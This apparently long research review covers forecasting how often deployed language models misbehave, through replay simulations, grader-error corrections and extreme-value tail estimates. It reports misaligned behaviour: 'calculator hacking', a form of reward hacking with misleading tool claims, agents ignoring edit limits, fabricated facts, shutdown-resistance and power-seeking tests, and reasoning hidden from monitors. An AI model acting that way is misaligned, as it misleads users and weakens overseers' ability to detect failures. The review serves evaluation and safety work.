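A forecast is a fair test only if the forecaster can't adjust it after seeing the result. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions and statistical tests on a public site on 6 March 2026, which they say was before GPT-5.4's release. OpenAI dated the model's system card 5 March, so the order is not entirely clear, though time zones might explain the difference. After the release they made the replay software more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new predictions. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April.

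They then found two mistakes. One was in the Challenging Prompts estimates. The other was a copying error in the registration, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This error made the old rate look like a much worse forecast than it was. They corrected both mistakes, although each correction weakened the case for their method.

| Version of the comparison | Simulation better than the old rates | Simulation better than Challenging Prompts |
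|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| April forecasts after the corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The last p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The first row matters most for a developer because it contains the only forecasts that OpenAI could have used when it decided to release GPT-5.4. Neither comparison in that row had a p-value below 0.05.

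The April changes did not improve every forecast either. In the system card, OpenAI predicted that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, a failure rate of 46.6 per 100,000. The April forecast of 36.5 was further from the real rate of 63.4.

### Calculator hacking

With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For example, a user who asked for 17% of 2,340 might get the right answer but think the model had looked something up. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking" and classes it as a form of reward hacking. The GPT-5.4 card lists it among the deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

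Few users would be hurt by a correct sum with a misleading account of where it came from, but the case matters because nobody had been testing for it. It was the only significant new misaligned behaviour that the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases, and it was the most common misaligned behaviour they measured in GPT-5.1. A fixed set of test prompts would have caught it only if somebody had thought to include sums and check how the model did them.

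Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release by having the model answer prompts from conversations with GPT-5. Their automated audit identified calculator hacking, a behaviour new with GPT-5.1, which ordinary requests triggered. The researchers conclude that the audit would have found the problem before release, but they call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. They also already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit.

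After GPT-5.4 was released, the researchers audited real conversations with it and found no new kind of failure. They had calculated in advance how common a kind of failure would have to be for the audit to be likely to catch it. In a sample of 700,000 replies, one that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 replies should appear about 20 times, and the chance of its appearing fewer than 10 times is about 0.5%. If there were up to ten such kinds of failure, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than 10 times would be at most 5%. The calculation assumes that the audit always notices a kind of failure that appears 10 times or more.

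OpenAI has some evidence on that assumption from a related system, which monitors its coding agents and rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI reported with GPT-5.5 that researchers deleted the description of a known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, then ran the monitor on examples of that kind. Of the examples it had rated 3 before the deletion, the monitor still rated 95% at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so they could overlook a new kind of failure even though the monitor had flagged it.

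Detecting calculator hacking was easier than predicting its rate. GPT-5.2 did it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

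### Why the forecasts were wrong

A replay can go wrong in two ways. The new model may behave differently in the replay software than in the live product, or users may send the new model different prompts from those they sent the old one. Once the new model is in use, the developer can separate these errors by replaying the new model's own conversations with the new model. The prompts are then the right ones, so any remaining gap between the replay and reality comes from the software:

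predicted rate ÷ real rate = (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations ÷ real rate)

The first factor on the right measures the change in prompts, and the second measures the error of the replay environment. Suppose the forecast is 20 per 100,000, a replay of the new model's own conversations gives 40, and the real rate is 50. The change in prompts contributes a factor of 0.5 and the environment 0.8, so the forecast is 0.4 times the real rate. If the factors were 0.5 and 2, they would cancel, and the forecast would match the real rate by luck.

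For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They say they have since fixed this.

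This is encouraging for future forecasts because a developer can fix its own software, unlike what users type. The developer can also choose old conversations more carefully. The team drew prompts from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but found signs that the most recent conversations would have been a better guide. Neither change would protect a forecast against a major new feature. The study covers upgrades of one product over several months, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what the model can do.

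A developer can measure the environment's error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 for GPT-5.5. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5, OpenAI then compared the two models' simulations, so that errors common to both would cancel.

The same idea can turn into a corrected forecast:

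corrected forecast = old model's real rate × (new model's simulated rate ÷ old model's simulated rate)

For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0. The correction would have raised GPT-5.4's forecast from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to its real rate of 63.4. But for sexual content, the correction would have lowered the forecast from 92.1 to 81.4, further from the real rate of 110.2. The correction works only if the environment distorts both models' rates by about the same factor.

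The GPT-5.6 card also shows how quickly a forecast can become impossible to check. OpenAI published predictions for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with GPT-5.5's real rates. The harassment forecast was 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 in the April card and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the July card. Most of that drop presumably comes from the new method, since OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it ran both models through the same simulation. A developer that improves its simulation should therefore keep the old version running until it has checked the old forecasts.

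### Replaying work that uses tools

Replays are hardest when the model does more than write text. A coding agent such as Codex reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, sometimes making hundreds of tool calls in one task. By the time of the replay, the files have changed and a service that was down may be working again. The developer also can't let an untested model act on live systems, because any files it wrongly deleted would be real.

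OpenAI's solution is to have a second model play the part of the tools. When the new model runs a command, the tool simulator writes the output that the command would probably have produced. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that it can return the same result when the new model makes the same call
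- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can actually run commands that need nothing from outside
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the team showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a task with a real ending and a simulated one, and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge could only guess and would pick the simulated ending half the time. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds.

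That result is less conclusive than it sounds. The simulator and the judge were the same model, so the judge may have missed errors that a different model or a programmer would notice. The team tried to reduce this risk by spending eight rounds improving the instructions for both the judge and the simulator. The original conversation also helps least when the new model acts differently from the old one, and new kinds of failure seem most likely to appear in those cases.

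A more direct check is to compare failure rates in the replay with those in real traffic. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the rates of misaligned behaviour matched, which OpenAI described as "just about" within the margin of error. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted slightly more misbehaviour in several categories, nearly all of it minor. The new model more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. Serious misbehaviour, rated 3 on the monitor's scale, occurred in about 10 of every 100,000 cases for both models.

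Simulated tools also need to fail as real ones do. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool errors often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulator that always returned a clean result would make the new model look better than it is. In a forum discussion of their work, one commenter adds that such surprises, for example a file that has changed since the model last read it, also make models suspect they are being tested, both in replays and in real use.

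### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers without access to OpenAI's conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of OpenAI's recent traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

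An outsider can use forecasts this rough to distinguish common failures from rare ones. A failure with a predicted rate of 200 per 100,000 is very probably more common than one with a predicted rate of 5 per 100,000. But the forecasts are off by an average factor of 2.44, so they can't reliably show whether a new version has changed a rate by a factor of 1.5.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in real use, although people had written those prompts more than a year before the model existed. Across all the predictions, 95% fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. However, the errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tool use and long tasks, including fabricated facts and lying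 about tools, as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error grew most, roughly tripling, for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can hardly detect without seeing the model's doubts.

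WildChat also lets researchers put the same prompts to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. For the 11 models that appeared in both studies, the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. However, a ranking doesn't show how often each model fails in real use, and only the other companies could check how well WildChat predicts failures among their own users. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models.

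### The limit of a single reply

Each replay produces only one new reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones, so replays could miss failures that build up over a conversation. Suppose a user was slowly becoming convinced that his neighbours were spying on him. The old model questioned the idea in its third reply, and he had calmed down by his tenth message. The new model would have agreed with him in the third reply, and his tenth message would then have been quite different. A replay from the tenth message starts from the calmer conversation, so the new model may well give a sensible reply.

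Replaying a conversation from the third message would catch the new model's first mistake, but not what followed from it. The grader also labels only the final reply, so it misses conversations that go wrong without any single reply breaking a rule.

One remedy is to continue the conversation, with another model playing the user. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. They published no figures from these experiments, so it is hard to know how large an improvement they could have missed. A simulated user may also react less strongly than a real one, or in a different way, and each additional turn leaves more room for such errors.

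The breakdown of errors for GPT-5.4 offers some indirect reassurance. In the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations, GPT-5.4 had normally written the earlier replies too. The rates in that replay differed from those in the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations by a factor of no more than about 2.5 in any of the 20 categories. That difference combines the effect of the earlier replies with any change in what users asked for. It may be limited because most ChatGPT conversations don't build towards a failure, in which case we could learn little from the average about the few that do. The comparison also covers only failures that a grader can see in one reply. OpenAI still lists longer simulations as a possible way to make the method more realistic.

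## Turning flagged replies into a rate with a margin of error

A replay ends with a count, such as 124 flagged replies out of 100,000. The count can differ from the true number of failures because the grader misses some failures and flags some good replies. It also depends on chance, since another sample of 100,000 replies would have contained more or fewer failures. For rare failures, the grader's mistakes are often the bigger problem, and grading more replies doesn't correct for them.

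### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Sensitivity is the share of failing replies that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of good replies that it leaves unflagged. Since flags come from both failing and good replies,

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

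Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose that a model falsely claims to have run a search in 30 of every 100,000 replies, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The grader would flag 24 of the 30 false claims. It would also flag 0.1% of the 99,970 good replies, which is about 100. About four-fifths of the resulting 124 flags would be wrong, but the formula would correct the count to 30.

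This works only if the developer knows the specificity almost exactly. If the developer assumes 99.92% instead of 99.9%, the same 124 flags give an estimate of about 55 per 100,000. Assuming 99.88% gives about 5, and 99.87% gives a negative rate. The estimate depends much less on sensitivity here. Assuming 70% instead of 80% raises it only from 30 to 34.

Real graders have this problem even when failures are far more common. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models as checkers of citations in research papers. If 2% of citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags would be false alarms. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but an even larger share of their flags would be false alarms.

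Every day, Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that they write the model's instructions mainly to reduce false flags, because these cause most of the error when violations are rare. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate. In the search example, the false-positive rate is about 80% of the flagged rate.

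False flags can also hide a real change. If the true rate of false search claims tripled from 10 to 30 per 100,000, the flags would rise only from 108 to 124.

### Checking the flags instead

To measure a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to read about 96,000 good replies, and the corrected failure rate could still be anywhere from 5 to 55 per 100,000 replies. If they read only 1,000 good replies, there is a 37% chance that the grader flags none of them, in which case the developer would take the specificity to be 100% and estimate a failure rate of 155 per 100,000.

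Published corrections often rest on much smaller samples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. The correction used a specificity of 91 out of 94, so the false-positive rate could be from roughly 1% to 9%. That may be precise enough for something common, but it would be useless for a failure that occurs 30 times in 100,000.

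It is usually better to have people check the flags. In the example, they would read 124 replies and confirm 24 failures:

true rate = flagged rate × share of flags that people confirm ÷ sensitivity

This gives 24 ÷ 0.8, or 30 per 100,000, without any estimate of specificity. Similarly, when its measured rate jumps, Pinterest reruns the labelling and sends the flagged items that most influence the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real.

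The developer still needs the grader's sensitivity, which has to be measured on failures that somebody found without the grader's help. If those failures are mostly blatant, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the corrected rate too low.

The choice of grader should also depend on how easy its flags are to check. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing graders by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which can favour the wrong grader when failures are rare. A grader with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity averages 97%, compared with about 90% for the grader in the example. But in every 100,000 replies, it would flag about 1,000 good ones along with 28 or 29 failures, so people would have eight times as many flags to read.

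### Recent methods and how well they did

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to model graders and add a margin of error. It allows for chance in the graded sample and in the human-labelled replies that supply the sensitivity and specificity:

variance = [F(1 − F) ÷ N + (1 − R)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ G + R² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ B] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

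F is the flagged rate, R is the corrected rate, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. N is the number of graded replies, and G and B are the numbers of good and failing replies that people labelled. The 95% margin is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

The team tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The method's 95% intervals contained the true share of wins 95 to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

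Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. People label a random sample of the replies, the developer measures how far the grader's rate exceeds theirs in that sample, and then subtracts the excess from the grader's rate in the remaining replies. For instance, if the grader flags 126 per 100,000 in the labelled sample where people find 31, the excess is 95. If it flags 124 per 100,000 elsewhere, the corrected rate is 29. A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the grader:

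estimate = people's rate in the labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate elsewhere − grader's rate in the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the grader out of the estimate. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using human choices for about 10% of the comparisons. The PPI++ intervals came close to the target of containing the true value 90% of the time. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were about three times as wide. In some cases, the uncorrected intervals never contained it.

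These win rates were close to half, and the lowest nonzero rate in either team's simulations was 5%. The comparison changes considerably when failures are rare. The table applies the published variance formulas to the search example, with a true rate of 30 and one million graded replies. The last row comes from the same kind of calculation.

| How people's labels are used | Replies people read | 95% margin of error, per 100,000 |
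|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction, random replies | 100,000 | ±27 |
| PPI, random replies | 100,000 | ±21 |
| People's labels alone, ignoring the grader | 100,000 | ±11 |
| PPI++, random replies | 100,000 | ±10 |
| People check every flag, and 100 known failures supply the sensitivity | about 1,340 | ±5 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction and ordinary PPI do worse than using people's labels alone, because they add uncertainty about the grader's many false flags. Four-fifths of the grader's flags are wrong, so PPI++ gives the grader little weight and hardly improves on people's labels. Grading ten million replies instead of one million would narrow the Rogan-Gladen margin only from 27 to 25. Checking every flag does best, with about 1% of the reading, if the known failures are typical.

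A developer may only need to show that a rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into a flagged rate, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about the grader. Suppose the limit is 50 false search claims per 100,000 replies. With the example's grader, a true rate of 50 would produce 140 flags per 100,000. If the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly and graded a million replies, the cut-off would be 134 flags per 100,000, and a model with 124 would pass. If the grader's specificity were estimated from only 10,000 good replies, the cut-off would fall to about 88 and the same model would fail.

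Feng and colleagues call this loss from not knowing the error rates the "oracle gap". Their method had less power than PPI to show that a safe model is safe. They accept this because the method also shows the developer what kind of mistakes the grader makes.

### Using one model's correction for another

Reusing a grader's accuracy measured on an old model's replies can badly distort the estimate for a new model, but developers will be tempted to do it because measuring accuracy again takes a lot of work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, however, a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points, with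 a confidence interval that excluded zero.

This happened because Mistral Large judged Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly placed Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points.

A small drop in the grader's accuracy would make the estimate in the search example far too high. If the new model's style lowered the grader's specificity from 99.9% to 99.8%, and the developer reused the old figure, they would estimate a rate of 155 when the true rate was 30.

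PPI has a different weakness. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if failures are more common in the human-labelled set than in the replies being measured. This happens when a developer deliberately collects failures to test the grader. The Rogan-Gladen correction is still valid in that case if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Dobi and colleagues measure these rates on a subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample, so that it has the same mix of easy and difficult cases.

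### Failures the grader cannot see

A grader that has learned the same false fact as the tested model will probably pass a reply that states it. Suppose half of a model's factual errors are obvious, and the grader flags 95% of those but only 10% of the rest. Its sensitivity is 52.5%. Measuring sensitivity only on obvious errors would give 95%, and a correction using that figure would put the error rate at little more than half its true value.

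A grader from another company may help, but it can still miss the same errors as one from the same company. In Fiedler's biology test, both graders were especially poor at recognising Gemma 3's wrong answers, though only Gemma 4 was from the same family and the other grader was Mistral Large. For failures such as false claims about searching, a log of what the model did is better evidence than a second model's assessment.

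Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated its GPT-5 Thinking graders but that the graders may be imperfect. They don't publish the graders' sensitivity or specificity. The forecast and real rates are both rates of flagged replies, so comparing them tests how well the simulation predicts flags.

A low flagged rate limits the number of false flags. The grader flagged 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for extremism, so its specificity on that traffic must have been about 99.995% or higher. Most of those flags could still have been false, and the flagged rate doesn't measure how many failures the grader missed.

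Graders can't distinguish some failures from honest mistakes without seeing the model's chain of thought. For example, OpenAI's category of fabricated facts covers information that the model presents as true although its chain of thought indicates otherwise. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions. If that lowered the grader's sensitivity from 80% to 40%, the number of correct flags would halve even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed. People checking the same text couldn't detect the drop in sensitivity, so the developer might mistake the fall in flags for an improvement in the model.

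### How much the count varies by chance

Even a perfect grader would leave sampling error. If N replies are independent and each has the same chance p of containing the failure, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The usual 95% interval for the rate is

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ N)

For 30 failures in 100,000 replies, the 95% interval from the normal approximation runs from about 19 to 41 failures. For three failures, the interval starts below zero, which is impossible for a count, and for no failures it has zero width.

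Jeffreys smoothing avoids both problems. It starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption about which rates are plausible before seeing any data, and updates it with the failure count. The average of the updated distribution is (failures + ½) ÷ (replies + 1), the formula Williams and colleagues use for their forecasts. The middle 95% of the distribution gives an interval, which conventionally starts at zero when there are no failures.

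| Failures found in 100,000 replies | Smoothed rate, per 100,000 | 95% interval, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.8 to 8.0 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 5.1 to 17.7 |
| 30 | 30.5 | 21 to 42 |
| 100 | 100.5 | 82 to 121 |

Adding half a failure to the count matters only when there are very few failures. If none of the 3,000 replies in a test are failures, the smoothed rate is about 17 per 100,000, which reflects the size of the test more than the model's behavior.

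In that situation, an upper limit is more useful than a single estimate. The chance of seeing no failures in N independent replies is (1 − p)^N, or approximately e^(−Np). It falls to 5% when Np is about 3, which gives the rule of three:

95% upper limit after no failures = 3 ÷ N

If no failures are flagged in 3,000 replies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or 100 per 100,000. To bring that upper limit down to 1 per 100,000, the developer needs 300,000 replies without a flagged failure, or 375,000 if the grader catches only 80% of failures.

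The rule also explains why people can't easily find the grader's misses by reading unflagged replies at random. In the search example, the grader misses 6 failures per 100,000 replies. People who read 3,000 unflagged replies would probably find none, and could then conclude only that the grader misses fewer than about 100 per 100,000.

All these intervals assume independent replies, but replies to the same user often aren't independent, so the true margin is usually wider. Rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of this. An interval calculated from one week's replies may therefore be too narrow for forecasting the following month's rate.

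### How common a new failure must be to be found

The rule of three applies to a failure that the grader is already looking for. An audit for unknown kinds of failure may need several examples before anyone recognises a pattern. OpenAI registered a threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, on the assumption that the audit recognises any new kind of failure that appears at least ten times. At that rate, 700,000 replies should contain about 20 examples, so fewer than ten would be very unlikely.

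For a sample of any other size, the same calculation gives

detection threshold ≈ 20 ÷ number of replies

With the 200,000 conversations that OpenAI sampled for each of the earlier models, the threshold would have been about 10 per 100,000.

The threshold depends heavily on what is assumed about the audit. If the audit recognised only half of the occurrences, the threshold for 700,000 replies would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If a single example were enough, the threshold would fall to about 0.8 per 100,000.

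A failure rarer than the threshold may still turn up, but the developer can't rely on seeing it. One that occurs once per 100,000 replies has about a 17% chance of appearing at least ten times in 700,000. If a model writes a billion replies a day, a failure just under OpenAI's threshold would occur about 28,000 times a day.

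## Failures too rare to appear in the test

When a test contains no failures, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Testers can learn more by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model fails when it answers that prompt once.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. The requests were plain questions with no jailbreak. The team first had each model write one answer to each request by always choosing the most probable next fragment of text. They then drew 10,000 random answers to every request, and a judge model scored these for harm.

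| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on the single try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even the ranking of the models depended on how many answers the team drew per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 answers per request, and to more requests beyond that.

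The last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 refusals, about 63% of requests would have at least one flag even if the model never failed. For Olmo, the figure was 17.9%. Even if all of Olmo's flags were false, that would be only about 2 false flags per 100,000 answers, so the judge's error rate on Olmo's answers can't have been much higher than that. If the judge was equally accurate on the other models, most of their flagged requests did receive a harmful answer.

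### The average prompt and the worst prompt

Evaluators can use elicitation probabilities to estimate the average rate of the failure over all traffic, or the probability that the model fails on the worst prompt it is likely to receive. These estimates need different methods.

Suppose 100,000 users each send a different prompt. In one case, the model fails half the time on one prompt and never on the others. In another, each prompt has a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a failure. Both cases average 0.5 failures per 100,000 replies, but the worst prompt has an elicitation probability of 50% in the first and 0.0005% in the second.

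If the failure is falsely claiming to have run a search, the developer mainly needs the average failure rate. The worst prompt matters more when a single failure could be a disaster, such as giving working instructions for a chemical weapon. It also matters when people can share prompts. If someone posts the prompt that fails 50% of the time on a forum, thousands of people may copy it, and the old average will then be too low.

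### Extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic-led project, uses a sample of prompts to forecast how badly a model will respond to the worst prompt in a much larger set. The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

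The forecaster draws a sample of prompts, estimates the elicitation probability p of each, and converts it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for a chance of 1 in a million, −2.22 for 1 in 10,000 and 0.37 for 1 in 2. The forecaster then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to them:

ln(share of prompts that score above s) = a × s + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores. Among n prompts, we can expect about one to be in the top 1/n, so the forecast for the worst comes from setting the share to 1/n:

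worst score among n prompts = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

Reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−score)).

The straight line has some theoretical support. For many kinds of distribution, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows the Gumbel distribution, and the upper tail then becomes a straight line when plotted this way. This is why the procedure is called the Gumbel-tail method. Extreme value theory allows two other shapes, however. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel shape because it often fitted and by analogy with how language models improve during training.

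In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. To keep the arithmetic short, we can draw the line through these two points instead of fitting all ten. The two-point line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

| Number of prompts | Forecast score of the worst | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst |
|---|---|---|
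| 100 (observed) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (observed) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failure. But if the trend continues, one of the first 100,000 prompts will make the model fail about once in 60 tries.

If the same line describes all prompts and not only the highest ten, it can also be used to calculate the average failure rate. In this example, the average would be about 0.13 failures per 100,000 replies, and more than 90% of it would come from prompts worse than any of the 1,000 tested. Averaging the measured probabilities would therefore usually give a figure that is far too low.

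Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once, which they call the aggregate risk:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In the example, it is about 12% for 100,000 prompts. Many prompts that are each unlikely to cause a failure can together create a high aggregate risk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

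Most of the tests by Jones and colleagues concerned dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract that information. The team measured how four models responded: the released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both from before fine-tuning.

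Sampling enough answers to 100,000 prompts for each substance would have taken a great deal of computation, so for most of the experiments the team measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it. The model calculates these probabilities anyway, so a single pass is enough. However, this method misses the same instructions when they are worded differently.

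The team also tested for misaligned actions. They generated 100,000 system prompts that assigned the model a job and a personality, then asked multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The next table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of 10 and 2 means a factor of 100. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts determine its forecast for extreme ones.

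| What the team forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Harmful information: aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts that produce one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

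An average error of 1.7, or a factor of 50, is large, but many of the probabilities were for one exact sentence and were so small that a forecast could be off by several powers of ten and still be close to zero. When the team forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, the result was within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. The method forecast too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and that difference may matter more for a safety decision than the average error.

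In the most realistic test, which was smaller, the team drew 100 answers, and sometimes 500, from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key word for the substance. This method is crude, since a refusal could also contain the word, but it counts the instructions however they are worded. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average (a log10 error of 0.17). They correctly predicted whether more than half of the answers to that prompt would be harmful 75% of the time.

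Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could draw fewer answers in such a test by sampling a few for every prompt, then continuing only with the prompts that might reach the top ten. They also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attacks. They chose the better model 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the difference was large. Always choosing the model that was more often better would have been right 54% of the time.

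The forecasts covered up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the team had measured. At that ratio, a developer would have to measure a million prompts to forecast the worst of a billion. Jones and colleagues expect the line to stay accurate at larger ratios, but this is hard to check. The measured prompts and the later ones also came from the same generator, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on different kinds of prompts.

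### When the visible tail misleads

Will Schwarzer and Scott Niekum worked out mathematically when such a line goes wrong. In Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the error of the forecast for the worst case has four parts:

forecast − actual worst score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term comes from fitting a line to only a few points, and it depends mainly on how many points there are and how far the line extends beyond them. With ten points and a hundredfold extrapolation, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it makes the forecast too high on average. Overestimating is the safer error, but an individual forecast can still be too low by chance.

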